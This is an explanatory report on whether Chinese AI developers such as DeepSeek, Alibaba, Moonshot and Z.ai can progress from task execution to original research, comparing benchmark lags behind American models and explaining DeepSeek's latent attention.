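# Can Chinese AI developers move from executing tasks to original research and organisation-scale AI?

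## What is the question, and who are the Chinese developers?

More than a dozen Chinese organisations build large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, computer code and, increasingly, images. Their best models score close to the best American ones on many published tests and usually cost less to use. People who follow the field disagree about how much this matters, because a model can be very good at specified work and still be of little help when nobody yet knows what the work should be. Public debate also tends to confuse two questions: whether Chinese developers can invent new ways of building AI, and whether their models can produce new ideas themselves and perhaps carry on the work of a whole organisation.

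### Executing, inventing and running an organisation

Task execution means carrying out a specified task whose result somebody can check. A baker who follows a recipe for two hundred loaves is executing a task, because anyone can see whether the loaves have risen. A language model does the same when it fixes a reported bug or solves a contest problem. Reasoning-driven innovation means finding new and useful ideas, methods or results by reasoning, when no one has shown how. The baker would be innovating by working out how to keep bread fresh for a fortnight without preservatives, a problem that no recipe book solves and that may have no solution. Organisation-scale AI means one or many AI agents that together do the sustained, coordinated work of a company, laboratory or office. In a bakery, they would run the whole business for years without being assigned tasks, from ordering flour and setting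 shifts to noticing that a supplier has become unreliable.

The last two terms go back to a scale that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, showed its staff in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels: chatbots converse, reasoners solve problems at a human level, agents take actions, innovators aid in invention, and "organizations" do the work of an organisation. In PYMNTS' fuller account, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI then placed its own systems at the first level, close to the second.

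OpenAI's executives drew up these levels and, according to Quartz, could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. The published descriptions include no test for when a system has moved from one level to the next. Axios remarked that "reasoning" might prove as hard to specify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the vague term for AI with the full range of human abilities that the scale was meant to clarify. The order of the levels is an assumption. One AI system might handle all of an insurance office's claims, letters and payments without having an original idea, while another might prove a new theorem but be very bad at running a payroll. It is therefore safer to ask separately whether Chinese AI can invent and whether it can do the work of an organisation than to ask which level it has reached.

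### How developers make and test a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, piece by piece, and so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal about how arguments and programs usually go. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a useful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

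In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts at a task. The developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, lets it try many times, and reinforces the attempts that end in the right number. For broken code, the developer reinforces the repairs that pass the tests. No person has to read the attempts, so the training can run at enormous scale. The method suits task execution because it needs a result that a program can check. It is harder to apply to research, because no program can easily check whether an idea deserves a year's work. Much of the dispute is about how far skill gained in this way spreads to work that is harder to check. That uncertainty applies to American models as well.

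Developers can change a model a great deal through post-training, without training a new one from scratch. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its July model K3. ANI's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* attributes the upgrade to far more computing power in post-training. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the extra reinforcement learning covered hundreds of fields of work, and that Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers so that long documents take less computing power to process.

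Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives models practical tasks at a computer's command line, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University survey of Chinese models, notes that developers often report their own scores, and that US government testers got different results for many leading models when they ran the tests independently. It adds that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. A held-out benchmark addresses one weakness by keeping its questions private, so that developers cannot train models on them.

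Command-line jobs are work for an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to work through many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent can open a website and book a train ticket, whereas a chatbot explains how to book one.

The last distinction is between open and closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through an app or a paid connection that its owner controls. Open-weight models can still be impractical to run. IT之家 estimates that the weights of K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format, and even a heavily compressed copy is far too big for a home computer's graphics card.

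### The developers

In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main companies competing to build frontier models, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Seven Chinese developers matter most for the questions in this report.

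DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open model trained to reason step by step. *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* (Qu) reported that the company first sought outside investment in 2026, when it was looking for at least $300 million. *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) noted at the April preview of V4, the current generation, that it is open like its predecessors. DeepSeek lists its releases beside its announcement of an older model (DeepSeek, 2025). By November 2026, the list included the full release of V4-Pro in August and an October update of V4.1-Flash, from the cheaper and faster line.

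Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also designs its own AI chips, develops the Qwen model family. Its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, appeared on 16 November 2026. Alibaba kept it closed, although the Qwen series is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba had promised open versions of the smaller Qwen4 models, and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* reports that it released one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December.

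Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Its backers, who include Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm IDG, valued it at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】Kimi完成5億美元C輪融資* (2025). By October 2026 its valuation was about $50 billion, and Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) mentions a possible Hong Kong listing in early 2027. Its best model, K3.1 Pro, is open. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

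Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, at first only through its own services, and plans to publish the weights after finishing its safety work, according to マイナビニュース's *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Z.ai's management expected to release GLM-5.5, about four times the size of GLM-5.4, in December.

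ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant on language models from its Seed team. It has released some models openly, but its best-known success is Seedance, a video generator that Gul ranks among the most capable of its kind. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reports that co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff that Seed's pre-training datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top American laboratories. Zhang promised up to $70 billion over three years and did not expect ByteDance to catch up in language models before 2029 or 2030.

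MiniMax, a Shanghai company listed in Hong Kong, has the newest flagship of the seven. MiniMax (2026) describes M4, unveiled on 3 December, as the most intelligent model it has trained. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company designed M4 to run on Chinese chips and hopes to publish the weights within weeks, but concedes that M4 is well behind the best models outside China.

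Tencent, the games and messaging group that owns WeChat, released Hunyuan 4, or Hy4, in autumn 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* discusses Hy4 alongside open models and reports that it came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals.

Some of these companies are pursuing AGI, although Gul and others say that American companies chase AGI while Chinese ones care more about practical applications. That description may be fair for the industry as a whole. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026), a comparison of DeepSeek and Moonshot, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, regards consumer and business products as by-products of research towards AGI, and has ruled out work on video and 3D generation because he thinks it lies off the main path. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reports a rare public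 talk by Zhu Wenjia, who is in charge of post-training at ByteDance, in which he argued that a laboratory taking shortcuts to quick results now may never get near the upper limit of intelligence. Ambitions are easy to state, but these statements do rule out the simplest explanation for a lack of invention, that nobody in China is trying.

### Inventive developers and inventive models

Two releases from November 2026 show why the question about developers and the question about models need separate answers.

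The first is GLM-5.4. An ordinary language model passes text through a stack of layers once, each layer refining the output of the one before. Z.ai sends it through 28 of the layers twice, which deepens the computation without adding parameters. The Russian-language report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, traces the idea to a 2018 work, *Universal Transformer*. Z.ai found that models built this way from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computing, so its engineers adapted the finished GLM-5 to use the second pass. In a controlled comparison on a smaller model, this clearly improved results for about 10 per cent more training compute. It is debatable whether this is an invention or a good improvement on someone else's. Either way, Z.ai's engineers made the advance, and GLM-5.4 could be very well designed and still do only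 the tasks its users set.

Qwen4-Max is the opposite case, because the new result came from the model. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* gives Alibaba's account that the model discovered a molecule that could cool the next generation of computer chips, in one continuous 48-hour research session, and that experiments have verified it. The model's basic layout, a "mixture of experts" in which only some parts of the model work on each fragment of text, was certainly in use elsewhere before. But the coolant would be just as new even if Alibaba had built Qwen4-Max entirely from other people's published methods. A developer could in principle do no original AI research and still own a model that produces original research in chemistry.

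The two questions overlap in AI research, where a good enough model could supply inventions that its developer's staff had not. A country whose researchers lag in original work might use such a model to catch up, though its rivals might also use AI for research, with stronger models.

Sceptics see Chinese developers as fast followers, quick to reproduce and improve what others have shown to be possible. They expect models built this way, partly by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), to keep getting better at set tasks without opening a new paradigm in AI or doing original work. Their opponents argue that execution and invention draw on the same underlying ability, that Chinese laboratories already contribute original methods, and that these laboratories still trail the frontier mostly because they are short of chips and money.

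## Do high exam scores carry over to unfamiliar problems?

If Chinese models are good at set tasks and little else, as sceptics believe, their scores should drop on problems their developers could not prepare them for. Researchers who have tested this have usually found a drop, but they disagree about its size, partly because they measure different things. It is less clear that the drop is specific to Chinese models.

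### How researchers measure the lag

Testers tend to stop using a benchmark once models get nearly everything on it right, so scores from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare. Many researchers therefore convert scores into time. A capability lag of six months means that the trailing model now performs as well as the leading models did six months ago. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, matched several of its scores, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

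That is a backward-looking lag, which is what people usually mean when they say China is some number of months behind. A forward-looking lag is the time a trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. A developer four months behind that improves half as fast as the leader will need eight months to reach the leader's present position. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the forward-looking figure is a forecast, which depends on guesses about computing power, talent and how much AI will speed up its own development.

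Combining many tests in one figure takes some statistics. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, with models in place of students and benchmark tasks in place of exam questions. In its simplest form,

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. A computer can then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of results. This method assumes that a single number can describe each model's ability, which may be false.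 If the assumption holds, the model with higher ability has a better chance on every task, familiar or not.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used this method on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to rule out a faulty set-up.

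The test covered nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that were held-out. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. PortBench, built by CAISI, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another language, using hidden test cases to check that the new version works. The scores below are percentages, except in the last row.

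| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
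| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Estimated ability, in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

On the three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96 to 97 per cent, never more than three points below GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest flagship. On the two held-out tests, V4 scored 46 and 44 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 78. The two software tests give the clearest comparison, because GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both. V4 trailed it by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs, and by 34 on PortBench.

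The results for GPT-5.4 mini are a reason to be cautious about concluding that DeepSeek trained for the public test. This small, cheap American model scored 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost exactly V4's pattern, and it too got at least 90 per cent on every contest. Some of what looks like Chinese developers training for the tests may be how any weaker model scores when many of the tests are too easy to separate it from a strong one.

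The comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 suggests otherwise. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but scored 16 points lower on PortBench and 17 lower on ARC-AGI-2. If a single ability determined all these scores, the same model should lead on every test. The mathematics margins are small, since five points on a 30-problem contest is one and a half problems. Still, V4 seems better at contests than its performance on less familiar work would predict.

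CAISI estimates V4's ability at 800 points and GPT-5.5's at 1260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should therefore be about 12 times V4's (between 10 and 16 times, allowing for the stated margins of error). Where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. But on a contest problem that V4 solves 97 per cent of the time, the same advantage raises the chance only to 99.8 per cent, so scores near the ceiling cannot reveal a gap of this size.

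The formula produces the twelvefold ratio, but comparing total scores does not. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, scores of 79 and 46 per cent correspond to odds that differ by a factor of only 4.4. The factor is smaller partly because a benchmark includes tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do.

CAISI's results put V4 level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older. DeepSeek's own report, which used a different selection of tests, put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changes the estimated lag by about six months, and critics of CAISI attack its choice. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. It adds that the gap has stayed roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a private research firm, whereas CAISI's chart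 shows it widening. CAISI also built two of the three tests on which V4 did worst, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because it is private.

CAISI replies that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This rules out cherry-picking after the fact, but the designers may already have had a fair idea of where Chinese models are weak. The overall result also depends on CAISI's decision to weight each field equally, which makes ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, count for as much as the three mathematics contests together.

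The limits that CAISI set on how much text a model could read and write during agent tasks may also have biased the results. Chinese models tend to be wordy. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a study led by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens (fragments of text) as its OpenAI rival to reach much the same result. The same limit could well lower V4's score more than GPT-5.5's, though nobody knows by how many points.

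The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests, which give CAISI's finding support from outside the United States. They support a lag of several months on hacking, but also show it shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow hacking tasks AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025). For open models generally, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

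### Public and private tests

In *how far behind are open models*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Their comparison bears more directly on whether exam scores carry over, because it separates benchmarks by whether developers could have seen the questions. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model crossed each threshold the first open model did. This gave them about 110 measurements of the lag.

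Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. These figures compare open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones, but the results from July 2024 onwards were basically the same when the team included only Chinese open models.

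The method makes the lag look longer than it is. When an open model crosses several thresholds at once, it can add several measurements, including some for thresholds that closed models had crossed long before. The team counts each pair of models only once per benchmark and drops a threshold if another open model would probably have crossed it sooner, but the remaining old gaps still go into the analysis. When a reader asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind at one point, the team replied that the model was closer to the frontier than that, and that ten months was the age of a gap it had closed. When asked about V4's 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the team agreed that an official score in that range would close gaps of about five months against some models and eight or nine against others. A model can therefore be 33 points behind the current leader on a test but only five months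 behind on part of the same test, because frontier models had improved very quickly on these puzzles.

Ihle and colleagues list other reasons why private tests may exaggerate the Chinese lag. Testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and a poor installation can lower the scores. They also usually try more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model reaches a given score early by luck. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the makers of closed models may have seen ARC questions when testers sent them to their servers. However, the team suspects that the gap in real work is even larger than the gap on private tests, because even private benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to check, and developers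 train on such tasks for that reason.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, after Ihle's analysis, and its results are mixed. Hindustan Times reports that it was about seven months behind American models on WeirdML, a private set of odd machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. On 19 June, after the model's launch, Artificial Analysis released a new office-work exam with messy files and conflicting information. Z.ai could not have trained for it, and GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, which was two months old. Ihle took the combined results as a sign that America's lead was steady and not widening.

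According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released, and its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put it about six months behind, compared with eight for V4 two months earlier. Some of this improvement may be due to a change in the tests, which no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weak spots. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, within the margin of error of V4's 44, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the one coding test that Z.ai could not have seen.

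By then, contest mathematics scores no longer showed which models were stronger. GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent on one contest, while Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when the testers left out a formatting instruction Z.ai had supplied. That drop is larger than the gap between most of the leading models.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. His report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind the US.

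scaling01 looked at what the 35 benchmarks contained and was less impressed. Twenty-four tested vision or agent work, there was no serious mathematics beyond a few familiar sets, and nothing tested pure reasoning, very long documents or hacking. The analyst accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of the American frontier, and put it at the frontier for writing fast code for AI chips, which is useful in research. But early results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showed K3 on FrontierMath still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

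K3's measured lag depends on the index. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scaling01 calculated from the early results. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers are strong. Epoch's index uses item response theory and includes a measure of how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, so success on a hard and informative test counts for more. scaling01 regards the first index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the second as a measure of general ability, which seems a fair way to reconcile them. The projected lag was longer. On Moonshot's own trend, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its release in April 2026, and on the trend for China as a whole it would take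 11 months.

### Three reasons why scores might not carry over

The simplest possibility is that the questions leaked. Public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, and can end up in a model's pre-training text without anyone cheating, unless the developer filters them out. A leaked question inflates the score on that question but does little for new ones, so a model that relied on leaks would do badly on any new exam. GLM-5.2 did well on the new office-work exam, so leaks cannot be the full explanation, at least for that model.

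A developer can also tune its models towards known types of test without seeing the questions, as a school drills its pupils on past papers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits this well, because tasks that a program can check make good benchmarks and good training exercises. The resulting skill is real but may not extend far beyond tasks of the same type. Hindustan Times reports Tveit Ihle's view that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

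American laboratories also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, about a later Z.ai model, describes subtle tuning of this kind as standard in the industry and notes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. That practice would affect a follower more than a leader, if only because a follower trails on more benchmarks. It would also produce the pattern that Ihle and colleagues found, even if national habits of mind played no part.

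The third possibility is that Chinese models are trained more narrowly. A laboratory with many business customers sees what people want done, and where its models fail, across thousands of kinds of work. Ihle and colleagues think that the big closed laboratories have more varied data for this reason and care relatively less about benchmark scores. Interconnects says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it treats the benchmark scores as genuine. Hindustan Times links the narrowness to the shortage of advanced chips, which pushes Chinese laboratories to catch up through post-training. It says Chinese models often excel where answers are clearly right or wrong but do worse on open-ended problems that need sustained independent judgement.

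These explanations lead to different predictions. If leaked questions raised the scores, new questions of the same type would be enough to lower them. If a model was drilled on certain types of test, it should cope with new questions of those types but do badly on a new type. If its training was narrow, it should be weak across whole fields that the developer neglected, even on public tests. There is some evidence of narrow training in hacking, where V4 did worse relative to GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, than on either held-out test. PortBench fits the drilling explanation better, because the models do poorly on it even though rewriting software is close to what they train on. Probably all three explanations apply, in proportions that differ between models.

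The Hong Kong study *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models available by September 2025 on olympiad problems. Three former members of olympiad training teams, one of them an international silver medallist, marked the solutions for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method. Ordinary contest benchmarks instead use a program to compare final numbers, so a model can get credit for a correct number reached by a bad argument.

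GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 48, and the top four models were all American. Alibaba's Qwen 3, among the best of the Chinese models, scored 28, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 20. On originality of method, GPT-5 scored 44 and Qwen 3 scored 28. R1 was over half a year older than GPT-5, which explains part of the difference between them, and every model in the study is now obsolete. But Chinese models of that period already did well on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, and they were far behind in this study, where markers read every step.

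### How the gap could be 2.7 per cent

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported near-parity less than three weeks before CAISI reported a lag of eight months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes its finding that the performance gap between the US and China "has effectively closed". According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking in March 2026 with 1,503 points, 2.7 per cent ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0.

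Those points are a rating like a chess player's. People compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and a model's rating rises as it wins votes from strong opponents. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, because the zero is arbitrary. With the same models and votes, the gap of about 39 points here would be 1.6 per cent if the organisers had started every model 1,000 points higher, and 8.4 per cent if they had started every model 1,000 points lower.

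Under the rating formula, a 39-point lead gives the American model a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of winning a vote against the Chinese one. So the two countries were close on this rating, but it measures which answer people like. Both models can presumably handle most questions that people think of asking, and then tone and layout can decide the vote. A close vote is thus compatible with a wide gap on PortBench.

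Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best entry scored 83.4. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. LiveBench has a true zero, so a percentage gap between scores is meaningful. But if the scores are read as shares of the available marks, DeepSeek's model also lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's, which makes the gap look much larger. Converting either figure into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

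### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record, on a single scale, of how far Chinese models lag American ones. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Using data through the end of 2025, it estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for open models are much lower than the seven-month average for Chinese models, but they also cover open models from other countries. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open models were on average three months behind the best models of any kind, or about seven points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By the end of May 2026 its estimate for the period since January was four months and eight points. Part of the difference from seven months comes from American open models, which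 were ahead of Chinese ones in the early years. Ihle and colleagues likewise found a notably longer lag before July 2024 when they counted only Chinese models. The seven-month average includes that early period.

The lag seems to have narrowed in mid-2026. K3's lag in July was 4.4 to 5.3 months, near the bottom of the historical range. CAISI's estimate had fallen from eight months for V4 to about six for GLM-5.2, though the tests had also changed, and the British institute found a similar narrowing in hacking. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

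In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. In July, K3 had ranked third on that index, and scaling01 had calculated that, if the trends held, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on it in February 2027. Four months later that looked very unlikely, which shows how unreliable such forecasts can be.

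The gap did widen on that index, but the size of the change is uncertain. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks before, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The nine-month figure is a projection, not a measurement. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind "in intelligence". This appears to be Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only hacking. For overall ability, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, also from late 2026, gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. That is close to Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, so the lag probably shrank over the summer and has since returned to about its usual length. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observed in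 December 2026 that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up.

These figures cover only released models. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable systems. If so, Chinese developers' lag behind American laboratories' internal models would have been longer.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the lag keeps shrinking and growing again. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and compares open and closed models on the benchmarks that mattered in each. At the start of an era, a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with an advance. Other laboratories then work out what it did and close the gap. In each era, open models have taken half as long as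 in the previous era to match the closed model that began it. On this account, a lag of a few months measures how fast the followers learn. It doesn't show whether a Chinese laboratory could begin an era itself, which depends on the methods it has invented rather than its models' scores.

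## Have Chinese labs invented new methods or improved known ones?

Chinese laboratories publish new methods with almost every major model, so the dispute is about how new their results are rather than whether they do research. Novelty can be divided into three grades. The lowest is a more efficient way to do a known thing. The middle grade is a method that laboratories elsewhere adopt because they find it better than what they had. The highest is a new paradigm, a change in how AI is built that opens a line of progress.

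The scale is rough because it combines how cheap a method is with whether other people adopt it. A cheaper method can move up a grade years after publication because more people have started using it, even if the method itself hasn't changed.

### What latent attention saves

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a transformer turns every token, or fragment of text, into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and takes in more of the values whose keys match well, a process called attention. The computer reuses the earlier keys and values for every new token, so it keeps them in memory in the key-value cache. The cache grows with each token, which limits how long a text the model can handle and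 how many users a chip can serve.

Each layer does this many times in parallel, with separate "heads" that can pick up different relations between words. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 has 128 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) explains that ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every head. With that method, V3 would need to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

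Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed summary instead. In V3, each token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers. A learned matrix reduces this list to 512 numbers, which the model stores. When the model processes a later token, other learned matrices expand the 512 numbers into keys and values for all 128 heads. The model also stores 64 numbers, shared by the heads, for the token's position in the text. The total is 576 numbers per token and layer, about one fifty-seventh of the 32,768 needed without compression. The compression does little harm, presumably because the heads' keys and values contain much of the same information and because training tunes the matrices together with the rest of the model.

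The factor of 57 overstates DeepSeek's advantage over rival developers, though, because they had already stopped storing a separate key and value for every head. In grouped-query attention, a technique from 2023, several heads share one key and one value. DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), compares V3 with two large models that use this technique. In the table below, the top row is calculated from V3's 61 layers at two bytes per number, and the last column multiplies each figure by 128,000 tokens, roughly the longest text V3 accepts.

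| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3, if it stored every key and value | 3,998 KB | 512 GB |
| Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B | 327 KB | 42 GB |
| V3 with latent attention | 70 KB | 9 GB |

Compared with real competitors, the saving was about five- to sevenfold, which is still large, especially since V3 has far more parameters than either competitor. Sharing keys and values also reduces accuracy somewhat. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) claims that latent attention gives better results than full attention, while DeepSeek's V3 report claims only that the two are comparable.

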